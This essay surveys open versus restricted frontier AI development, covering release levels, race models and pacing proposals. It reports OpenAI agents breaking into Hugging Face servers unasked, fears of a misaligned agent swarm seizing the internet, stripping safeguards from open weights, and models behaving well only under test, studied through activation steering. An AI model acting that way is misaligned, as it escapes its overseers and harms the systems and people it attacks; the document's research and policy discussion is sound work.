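# Restricting frontier AI research: centralised control, open science and the choice of a capability threshold

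## What open and restricted AI development mean

Open development of artificial intelligence (AI) means publishing research and releasing models for anyone to use. Restricted development limits access to some or all of this work to the developer or a chosen group. A laboratory faces this choice whenever it has a result or model that may be dangerous. People disagree most about the choice when it involves frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

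In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI faced this decision about models they had already built. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who described a debate over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some people wanted no new training at all. The public could not use the unreleased models, but could already read some of the mathematics produced with them. An Anthropic mathematician had used a research version of Claude, the company's model, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and an OpenAI model had helped to produce proofs for hundreds of other problems.

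### The things that can be open

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) gave an early list of what a developer might be open about: science (algorithms and theoretical insights), source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. Bostrom described openness as a vector with several dimensions because a developer can be open about one of these and secretive about another, to varying degrees.

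His verdict depended on what was being shared. He thought sharing safety techniques was plainly good, as long as it did not give away too much else, and he generally welcomed openness about goals and governance because it builds trust between competitors. He had mixed views on openness about capabilities, which helps governments and the public prepare but may also make rivals race harder. Most of his doubts concerned science and source code, since sharing them would narrow the gap between competitors. He treated data much like code, but noted that it also raises privacy concerns.

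A company can disclose its progress in capabilities without letting others run its models. OpenAI did this in November 2026, when its chief scientist published the company's internal record of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, where a lower score is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) conceded that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but judged the need for shared safety measures more pressing.

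Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, argued that papers and data are less dangerous to share than code, because it is hard to rebuild a working program from a written description. For example, a reader of a paper on neural networks may fail to reproduce its results without the right training settings. She also proposed that a developer could publish the code for the objective function, which specifies what a system is optimising for, and withhold the code that does the optimising. Outsiders could then check the objective without being able to run the system.

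Much of the present dispute is about weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which neither Bostrom nor Krakovna treated separately. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that they can do so without the resources needed to develop such a model from scratch.

Findings and weights therefore raise different problems. Readers of a finding, such as a better training method, still have to turn it into working code, and they need data, computing power and skill to build anything with it. But a good method can improve every later model that anyone trains, and a rival may discover it independently whether or not the first laboratory publishes. Weights are a finished product with a fixed level of ability, ready to run on suitable hardware. They do not reveal how the developer chose its data or trained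 the model. A laboratory can therefore practise open publication, making its findings, methods or code available to everyone, without releasing its weights. It can also release its weights while keeping its methods secret. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are a model's output, so they belong to neither group. Someone who reads them learns about mathematics but almost nothing about how to build the model.

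### From secrecy to download

Models can be open or restricted to different degrees. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels, based on the systems that developers made public between 2018 and 2022. The levels differ in what outsiders receive and in how much the developer can later take back.

| Level | What outsiders receive | Can the developer withdraw it? | Example |
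|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | There is nothing to withdraw | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Successive versions of the model | The developer can halt before the next stage | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
| Hosted | A simple interface to a model on the developer's servers | Yes | Midjourney's image generator |
| Cloud or API | A connection through which other software can query the model, sometimes with further training | Yes | OpenAI's GPT-3 at its launch |
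| Downloadable | The weights, without some of the data or code | No | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | No | BLOOM, from the BigScience research community |

Staging concerns the timing of a release, and a developer can combine it with other levels. In 2022 Stability AI first hosted its image model Stable Diffusion and planned to release the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days. Gating, which means selecting who may use a system, can also be combined with different levels. When Anthropic launched two hosted models in June 2026, it opened Fable 5 to all users and limited Mythos 5 to selected partners, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Gating works less well for downloadable models. Solaiman observes that a developer cannot fully monitor whether approved users pass the files on,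 although gating still makes access somewhat harder.

Structured access is in the middle of the spectrum. It means letting people use a model through a service its developer controls, without giving them the weights. The developer can then enforce rules of use, watch for abuse and revoke access (*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, 2026). But this limits outside researchers, who can study only what the service lets them reach, whereas people who hold the weights can examine the model directly.

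People use the terms for open models loosely. Seger and colleagues (2023) note in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that "open-source" commonly refers to two of Solaiman's levels, ungated downloads and fully open systems. CSET would reserve the term for models whose licences meet the established criteria for open-source software, and the licences of many downloadable models do not. "Open-weight" is the safer term for a model whose weights anyone may download, whether or not its data and training code are public.

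Solaiman found that, in the years she covered, language models with fewer than six billion parameters (the learned numbers) tended to be open, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. That pattern has weakened. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. By the company's own assessment, it outperforms some closed frontier models in certain categories, though it trails the best from Anthropic and OpenAI. This claim explains why arguments about open weights now also concern frontier models.

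### What a developer can take back

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Anthropic restored customer access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The company could withdraw the models because they ran on systems that it or its partners controlled.

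Nobody could have done this with a public download, because copies would have been on machines all over the world, beyond the reach of any order to the developer. Both sides of the debate accept this. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July letter in defence of open weights from companies including Meta and Microsoft, grants that released weights are beyond their developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied a few days later and disagreed with parts of the letter, but not with that. Published findings are just as hard to recall, because readers can still use a method that works after a journal retracts the paper.

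Withdrawal has limits even for hosted models. Switching off a service cannot take back answers users have already received, or stop someone who has stolen the weights from running the model. It also gives whoever controls the service a good deal of power. In June, for example, customers of every kind lost access to the models at once.

A laboratory that withholds a model this year can release it next year, but a laboratory that releases a model cannot take it back, which is a reason for caution. Bostrom made a similar point about policies. If closed development is easier to open than open development is to close, a project that starts open gives up a valuable option. But he also recognised that if a laboratory publishes freely while AI is weak and can stop at will once it becomes dangerous, it has not credibly promised to share anything. People who support openness because they fear a monopoly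 on advanced AI would then lose their protection just when they needed it.

Releasing a model's weights also weakens its safeguards. Some of a hosted model's protections are outside the model, in filters and in staff who watch for misuse and ban accounts, and downloaded weights don't include these. Others come from training the model to refuse certain requests, which anyone who has the weights can undo by changing them. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, the researcher Stephen Casper counted about 7,000 models on one public site that their makers had deliberately modified to lack safeguards. Casper reports that careful selection of training data improves resistance to such changes roughly tenfold, but a determined user can still overcome the protections known so far.

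Safeguards on hosted models also fail, and users do talk these models into giving forbidden answers, but the developer can notice the fault and fix it for everyone. Not every user who wants a model without refusals means harm. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face staff investigated. CBS News reports that they used open-weight models for part of this work because the safeguards on leading closed models had wrongly flagged their defensive work as an attack.

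### Who develops, what they share and how fast they go

Proposals to restrict AI often conflate three aims: to limit who develops powerful models, to limit what developers share, and to slow development. A person can support any one of these without the others.

Amodei's reply to the July letter separates the first two. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for military superiority or repression. He argues that open weights hardly affect this risk, since the most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its own army and security services. He wants to limit who can develop powerful models by keeping advanced chips from such governments. He worries separately that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and wants mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently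 capable models, open and closed. He rejects a ban on open-weight models as a category and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good.

Slowing down is also different from sharing less. If Anthropic and OpenAI kept their best models for internal use, they could still train new ones as fast as before, perhaps faster with the help of those models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and unreleased models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face. Withholding a model protects against outsiders who would misuse it, but much less against a model that its own developer cannot control. For that danger, the relevant question is whether to train the model at all.

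The summer's open letters divided in the same way. Willison (2026) discusses the letter on open weights alongside *Pacing the Frontier*, which was published four days later and signed by 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies. The first was about who should have access to models and the second was about how fast companies build them, so a reader could agree with both.

The aims affect one another. A government will find it harder to limit who develops frontier models if the leading developers publish their methods and weights. A laboratory that slows down may also worry more about what its rivals can learn from it.

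### Three positions and the terms of a threshold

On access to powerful AI, opinion falls into three broad positions.

- **Centralisation**, the concentration of frontier development or of control over it in one or a few organisations, appeals to those who think that powerful AI is safer in closely controlled hands, partly because, as Bostrom argued, a tight race leaves no developer free to pause for safety.
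- **Open science** appeals to those who hold that everyone should be able to study, use and improve AI, because wide scrutiny and dispersed power are safer and fairer than dependence on a few providers.
- **Conditional openness** is the view that developers should publish and release freely until a finding or a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the rule changes.

Many people favour openness for some parts of AI development and restrictions for others. For example, someone may want open publication of safety research at every level of capability, hosted access to the strongest models and free downloads of the rest. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues against government restrictions on open models but accepts that open and closed models suit different purposes.

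Conditional openness is the easiest of the three to agree with in general, but it is the hardest to state exactly because its supporters must say what the rule measures, at what level it takes effect and who decides that a model has reached that level.

One can measure dangerous abilities directly, as Amodei proposes with tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks (alignment means that a model behaves as its developers intend), or measure something more general that tends to rise or fall with them. Pachocki suggests using perplexity to limit development itself. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* raises two difficulties: laboratories train on different mixtures of data and divide text into units differently, so their scores may not be comparable, and the measure may miss abilities that a model gains in later training.

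Even if everyone accepts the measure, regulators still have to choose the level at which restrictions apply. On OpenAI's scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Models below 0.80 showed sharp gains in cybersecurity and mathematics, and at around 0.76 they began to solve long-standing mathematical problems consistently. These figures could help a regulator guess where new abilities will appear, but they don't determine how much risk to accept. The phrase "sufficiently capable" in Amodei's proposal doesn't settle that either. A threshold need not be a permanent barrier. Pachocki wants the industry to specify what developers must achieve before they go past the limit, and Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* recommends judging whether a release at a given level of capability is safe under current conditions, which may change as defences improve.

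Solaiman found in 2023 that decisions about access were mostly made by developers, who know their systems best but rarely have all the expertise needed to foresee the effects on society. Pachocki would have the laboratories agree on a common standard. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes that laboratories release open-weight models on a regular schedule, after the models pass independent risk evaluations, in return for protection from antitrust law. *MAIAM* has regulating bodies administer access. In June 2026 the US government made the decision itself, days after Anthropic had released its models, and its letter to the company gave no specific details of the national security concern.

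## The case for keeping powerful AI in few hands

When OpenAI began in December 2015, its founders planned to share all its work with everyone. Sam Altman, its co-chair with Elon Musk, expected that if many people had powerful AI, they would together stop the occasional bad actor, much as most people restrain the few who do harm. The blogger Scott Alexander objected at once, and Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, soon had doubts too. Their reasoning is still the simplest argument for centralisation.

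### A careless developer with a copy of the plans

*Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay on Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, describes a race between two developers. Dr. Good tests his AI until he is confident that it is safe. Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first, and he would win a fair race because skipping the tests saves years. Alexander hoped that the ablest researchers would understand the stakes and join Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good published his designs, Dr. Amoral could download them and run them on a supercomputer while Dr. Good was still testing, so the most careless developer would determine how soon the AI was first run.

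One of this argument's two premises is a hard takeoff, a very sudden jump from weak AI to AI far beyond human ability. Alexander thought this plausible by analogy with evolution, which took about 20 million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, but only tens of thousands of years to get from there to people with nuclear weapons. He suggested that once researchers have the basic principles, the rest may be mostly a matter of scale.

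The other premise is that the control problem, designing an AI that does what its designers intend, is hard. A superhuman system with a faulty goal might resist correction, so developers would have to find the fault while the system was still weak. That takes time, which Dr. Good loses if he publishes.

Alexander accepted that his conclusion depends on these premises. He agreed that openness makes sense if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, because there will then be many systems of roughly equal strength and people will mostly have to worry about who controls them. He still thought openness was a bad bet, because the harms it would prevent, even a company taking over the world, seemed to him far smaller than the likely destruction of humanity. People who fear concentrated power dispute that ranking.

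Sutskever made a shorter version of the case in a 2016 email, which Willison (2024) reproduces. He argued that if a hard takeoff happens and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, a laboratory that publishes everything makes it easier for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build an unsafe AI. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He thought the "Open" in its name could mean that everyone benefits from the finished technology, without a promise to share the science. In the short term he still favoured sharing everything, because this helped OpenAI recruit.

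Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, answered Alexander by pointing to the scale of computing resources that the first human-level AI would need. If only a few organisations have enough computers, few people can act on published plans, and Dr. Amoral has to be a large company or a state. This weakens Alexander's argument that the world would be at the mercy of its most careless member. It weakens Sutskever's argument less, because that requires only one unscrupulous owner of a great deal of hardware.

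Events since then give some evidence on both premises. Alexander's example of a hard takeoff was an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and proves the Riemann hypothesis by 1 February. The research version of Claude behind the proof of November 2026 followed years of gradually stronger models, so developers and governments had much more warning than in his example. That counts against the most sudden kind of takeoff, though progress could still speed up sharply once AI does most of the research. The worry about control looks better founded, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face attacked targets that nobody had asked them to.

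Alexander now also worries about dangers that don't require a takeoff. In 2026, he wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that open weights remove the possibility of gatekeeping and let criminals use AI for hacking or terrorism.

### What a close race costs the leader

Bostrom (2017) argues that openness shortens the leading developer's head start. If everyone can use the same algorithms and source code, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. This argument doesn't require a hard takeoff within weeks or a developer as reckless as Dr. Amoral.

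He gives two examples of how a leading developer might use that time. Suppose developers can only design and test a necessary part of the controls once the rest of the system works, and that this takes six months. A team with a one-year lead can do the work and still finish first, but a team with a one-month lead can't, and may lose its influence over what happens next to someone less careful. Or suppose that a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer who is far ahead can accept the slower system for a while and use the time to persuade others not to launch faster and more dangerous ones, whereas doing so in a close race would mean giving up the lead.

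If enough teams are near the frontier, at least one will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards, and a larger group finds it harder to agree to wait. An early critique, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, argued that OpenAI made the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind more dangerous by giving it a credible rival to race against. It also argued that OpenAI, by sharing results, made it easier for others to catch up, including some who might care less about safety.

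Bostrom also doubted Altman's hope that many AIs would keep one another in check. Developers who use the same published code may all copy the same flaw, so their systems could fail together. Even a balance between many AIs would not necessarily protect humans. He pointed out that competition among many modern humans did little to protect the other hominid species that lived alongside them.

Bostrom held these views tentatively and saw arguments for openness too. Outsiders may notice safety problems that a project's own staff would rather not see. Developers have less reason to rush if they trust that they will share in the benefits of AI whoever builds it first. If advanced AI is still far off, most of what a laboratory publishes today would have spread by the final stage of development anyway, so publishing it early does little harm. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now may also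 welcome faster progress, because more of them would live to benefit. But for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, Bostrom considered losing the option to slow down an important drawback of openness.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the trade-off between safety and speed mathematically. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which works as planned with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

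A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster. The maximum skill level, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is low, a weak team can win by taking more risks.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. The easiest case is the one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own:

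1. All teams choose the same *s*, so each has a chance of 1/*n* of winning.
2. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ.
3. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ.
4. The team might have won anyway, and now it would win with a more dangerous system. This costs it ε/*n*.
5. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at *s* = μ/(*en*).

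The risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. With more teams, each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose from making its own system more dangerous. Doubling the number of teams halves the level of safety if it was below the maximum.

A team's level of precaution, *s*, depends on what it knows about the other teams. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take fewer precautions. If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader's choice depends on its lead over the second team, Δ, and it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, again up to 1. The table gives the resulting risk of disaster when μ is 2.

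| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In the model, transparency can make a race more dangerous, contrary to what people usually expect. A team that learns it is weak realises it can win only by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. This is a possible objection to disclosures like OpenAI's publication of its internal perplexity scores. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements.

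Adding teams can lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, enmity is 0.5 and μ is 5, the formulas give a risk of 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the more teams there are, the less likely the winner is to be weak. More information can also lower the risk. When both μ and enmity are low, a race in which everyone knows everything can be safer than one in which each team knows only about itself.

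These results depend on the strong assumptions that the first AI determines the whole outcome, that there is only one race, that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, and that no customer, court or government punishes a careless team before it wins. If customers preferred safer systems, precautions might improve a company's position, and competition could even push companies to be more careful. μ and *e* are also hard to measure for real companies, so the percentages show the direction of an effect under these assumptions and are not forecasts.

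The model has no term for openness either. If Bostrom is right that openness brings more teams close to the front and makes them more equal, it would raise *n* and lower μ, and both changes usually increase the risk. But Armstrong and colleagues also list sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity, which lowers the risk. In the table, when everyone knows all capabilities, the risk is 42% for two teams with enmity 1 and 45% for five teams with enmity 0.5. So the model supports less openness only if the extra competitors matter more than the reduction in enmity.

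It supports merging projects more directly than it supports secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues call merging the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. Secrecy alone would leave the existing frontier companies racing one another.

### When one group is enough to publish

Groups may release something dangerous even when they are not competing. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several groups can take an action that affects them all, the group most optimistic about the action decides for the rest, and it may well be wrong.

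Suppose that ten independent groups have made the same discovery, that publishing it would do great harm, and that each group has a 5% chance of wrongly judging publication safe. The chance that at least one group publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 25 groups it rises to about 72%, even though each group is as careful as before.

This calculation treats the judgements as independent. In practice, groups read the same papers and consult the same experts, so they often make the same mistakes, which reduces the effect of adding more groups. If all the groups always reached the same verdict, the chance of publication would stay at 5% however many there were. If the ten shared a verdict half the time and judged independently the other half, it would be about 23%.

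The groups could also lower the risk by agreeing to publish only when most of them think it safe. A dangerous discovery would then be published only if at least six of the ten groups were wrong, and the chance of that is about three in a million if their judgements are independent. Giving every group a veto would block too much harmless research. If each group has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless discovery, at least one will block publication about 40% of the time. The curse is therefore a reason for groups to consult one another and respect a joint decision, which they can do without merging. Merging becomes more attractive if some groups would refuse to take part.

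People who favour centralisation also argue that more projects mean more chances of one badly aligned system. If each of ten projects independently has a 5% chance of producing such a system, the chance of at least one is about 40%. The arithmetic can be the same as in the unilateralist's curse, but the source of the danger is different. In the curse, all the groups judge the same discovery, and they can correct a mistaken group by talking to it. Separate AI projects build different systems, and one may turn out badly even if everybody involved agreed that it was safe, so a vote among the developers can't solve the problem.

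The claim about projects also depends on the premise that one badly aligned system can cause a catastrophe even when the others behave well. If the other systems could contain it, ten projects might be safer than one, since a single project that fails has no well-behaved rival to limit the damage. Shared code makes projects more likely to fail together, so each new project adds less risk but is also less likely to help when another goes wrong.

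### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Whether one bad system or one bad actor is enough to cause a catastrophe depends on whether attack is easier than defence. Alexander's essay opens with a fable in which attack is easier. In the 1920s, worried elites want to stop any one country from monopolising the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone can make from the parts of a Model T engine, but a mistake in building it destroys a hemisphere. They send instructions to every household, and both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

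Bostrom gave a more realistic example in 2017. Suppose biotechnology makes it cheap to engineer a microorganism that devastates the natural environment, while protection against it remains prohibitively expensive. If many independent actors have the technology, somebody will eventually release the organism, perhaps by accident, in a war or as part of a blackmail attempt, and the risk grows with the number of actors. He suggested the same could be true of cyberwarfare, drones or some technology nobody has thought of yet.

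Bostrom later generalised this into the vulnerable world hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless states become much better at stopping dangerous acts by individuals and at coordinating with each other. Someone who accepts this and thinks advanced AI is a technology that dangerous, or would help people invent one, has a strong reason to keep AI in few hands.

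The second step needs its own evidence. The hypothesis is about technology in general and doesn't identify which invention will be dangerous, or whether an AI model of a given ability is close to it. Alexander himself observed that several countries now have nuclear weapons and things have gone fairly well. That history doesn't settle the matter, because a nuclear weapon needs scarce material and a large industrial effort, whereas copying a computer file costs almost nothing. How well the comparison holds depends on how much hardware and skill someone would still need to do harm with the file.

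### Who would hold the technology

Supporters of centralisation have proposed several institutions, including a **single national project**, in which a government merges its country's leading AI projects or closes all but the best one. This would end the race between domestic companies. It would also pool their computing power, which might lengthen the country's lead over foreign rivals and give it time to work on safety. But a rival government might respond by speeding up. The effect on security is also uncertain, because a single project has fewer sites to guard and more money to guard them, but is a more valuable target for thieves.

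An **international laboratory**, often compared to CERN, the European physics laboratory, would also remove the race between its member countries. In the race model, it would reduce both the number of teams and the enmity between them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio favours a looser version, in which a coalition develops several systems in coordination, so that power is less concentrated than in one project. Bostrom saw a case for an even broader arrangement that he called a singleton, a world order with one coordinated decision-making body at the highest level. He stressed that many people could still share in its decisions.

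A **ban outside one licensed body** would let one organisation develop AI above a certain level of capability and require everyone else to stay below it. If states could enforce it, the ban would stop outsiders from building the same technology, which neither a national project nor an international laboratory would do. Some draft treaty rules would limit research as well as training. Of the three proposals, the ban comes closest to what the vulnerable world hypothesis calls for, because it also applies to developers who would never agree to join a common project.

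A central developer could train the basic model and test it for catastrophic risks, then let several companies adapt it and sell products based on it. Customers would then have some choice, though the companies would still depend on the central developer for their models.

### Slowing down without merging

In 2026 the fear of racing led to a different demand, called pacing: deliberately slowing the development of AI capabilities. Sutskever signed the July letter *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, meaning the use of AI to build better AI. They said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do this across the whole frontier (Fortune, 2026).

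The signatories did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Zvi Mowshowitz endorsed the request in TheZvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and read it as a call to prepare for future coordination without changing the present pace. The signatories wanted governments and companies to be able to buy time if they needed it.

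They turned to governments because none of the companies can easily slow down by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by carrying on whatever the others do, even though all of them would prefer that everyone stopped. This is close to the race model, for which Armstrong and colleagues suggested a remedy. Teams could agree to move away from the dangerous equilibrium, which they could do while remaining separate.

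In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive made the most detailed proposal (Amodei, 2026). He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of badly aligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

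He thought that earlier calls for a pause, in 2023, had made little sense because developers could have learned little about these dangers from the weak models of the time. Current models are capable enough to study, and he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
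- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned to legislation, calling for risk assessments, testing, audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its successors without effective human limits), and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei still considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

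Mowshowitz (TheZvi) supports much of this but doubts that it is enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that a company could game the risk reports, and that evaluators haven't received the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. He also criticises Anthropic's strategy of staying at the front so that rivals will copy its safety practices, because it also encourages them to race on capabilities. Early critics of OpenAI made much the same complaint.

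None of these measures requires companies to merge. A speed limit could apply to ten companies as easily as to two, and each could still build and sell its own models. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, claims that the US government could already, with little preparation, require American companies to pace development, though a commenter on its blog objected that no law gives the government this power. Centralisation could even speed up research, since one project with all the companies' computers might advance faster than any of them did alone. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk replied to Amodei that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

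Slowing AI development and centralising it are harder to separate in international politics. Amodei wants American companies to slow down without letting China overtake them, so his plan combines a slowdown with export controls on advanced chips and measures against the theft and unauthorised distillation of American models. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times criticised the plan as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly and exclude China from AI governance. Amodei gives a different motive, but the export controls would still help keep frontier development in fewer countries. President Trump rejected the slowdown for nearly the opposite reason, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

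## The case for open science

Supporters of open science think secrecy often hides mistakes, although supporters of centralisation treat it as a safeguard. If a laboratory keeps its work private, everyone else has to rely on its own account of how safe that work is. Supporters of open science also argue that people who can't study powerful AI will be less prepared for it, whoever builds it first.

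### Outside scrutiny and reproducible results

Outsiders have fewer reasons to overlook a model's faults than its developer, which knows the model best but has a product to sell and a launch date to meet. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), researchers who have the weights can audit a model for bugs, biases and differences between its developer's claims and its behaviour. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that open release lets more people test a model for vulnerabilities and work on improvements.

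Outsiders can inspect open-weight models, but few seem to do so. The cloud provider Ubicloud complains that dedicated independent safety studies of these models "barely exist". It compared three large ones, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.8, and found that Claude resisted attacks better. The open models' final answers looked safe, but the reasoning they wrote out beforehand contained the secret or forbidden material. This is one vendor's study and needs repeating before anyone relies on the ranking, but it is an example of an outsider finding a fault that standard tests miss when they grade only the final answer.

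Open weights also help researchers check one another's results. A second group can load exactly the same model and run the same experiment years later, whereas the developer of a hosted model can change or withdraw it, as happened to Fable 5 in June. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* concedes that nobody can repeat a model's training without the data and training code. People who download only the weights can therefore check what a model does, but are much less able to check the developer's account of how training produced that behaviour.

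### Why safety researchers want the weights

Some safety research requires more than asking a model questions. CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research* looked at how researchers use models in published papers. Most studies that involved fine-tuning a model (training it further on new data) or examining its internals in detail needed the weights. Researchers who used closed models almost always only prompted them and studied the answers.

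Recent work on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a safety test from ordinary use, shows what the weights add. A model with this ability could behave well in tests and badly afterwards, so its answers alone may mislead. Researchers look instead at its activations, the numbers it computes while it processes a text. The method has three main steps:

1. They compare the activations that test-like and ordinary texts produce, and find a direction that separates the two.
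2. They measure how far the activations for a new text point in that direction, which gives a score for how much the model treats the text as a test.
3. They add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, or subtract one, and see whether its behaviour changes. This is called steering.

Three studies from 2026 used parts of this method on open models. In June, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* reported that steering made models worse at distinguishing tests from real use. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering affected three separate tasks, while random changes of the same size had none of these effects. This suggests that the steering direction itself influences behaviour.

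In August, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) covered six open-weight models. It also compared four versions of Olmo 3 from different stages of training, which was possible only because the developer had released more than the finished weights. In September, *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) tested every layer of its models and concluded that larger models depend less on a test's format and more on its context. The August study rebuilt a measuring tool from an earlier paper by Hua and colleagues, and the September study reused a procedure that Nguyen and colleagues had published in 2025. Open science is supposed to let researchers try earlier groups' methods on new models in this way.

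Researchers use similar methods to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained further on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) takes a misaligned and an aligned response to each of 50 prompts and averages the activations over each response. It then subtracts the aligned average from the misaligned one for each prompt and averages the 50 differences. The researchers scale the result to length 1 and use this direction to trace the behaviour through the network. The direction may also pick up differences in content or style, so they don't treat it as a direct measure of misalignment.

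### Small models and frontier models

The models in the June study had between 4 and 9 billion parameters and those in the August study had between 7 and 49 billion, which is small by frontier standards. This fits an objection raised in a comment on *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 post on the dangers of open models. The commenter had the impression that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's large open models, V3 and R1, and preferred an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 (trained on its outputs) and another model with 32 billion parameters. If so, a laboratory could give outside researchers most of what they need by releasing good small models and keeping its largest one private. Others replied that researchers already used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and would probably move to larger ones as tools improved, but nobody in the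 exchange had counted how many researchers used each model.

Small models may be popular just because they are affordable. *Beyond Release* (2025) points out that many researchers may be unable to use an open-weight model that needs a lot of computing power. *AIs at the current capability level may be important* predicts that once AI does more of the research, computing power will become the bottleneck and experimenters may use models even further below the frontier.

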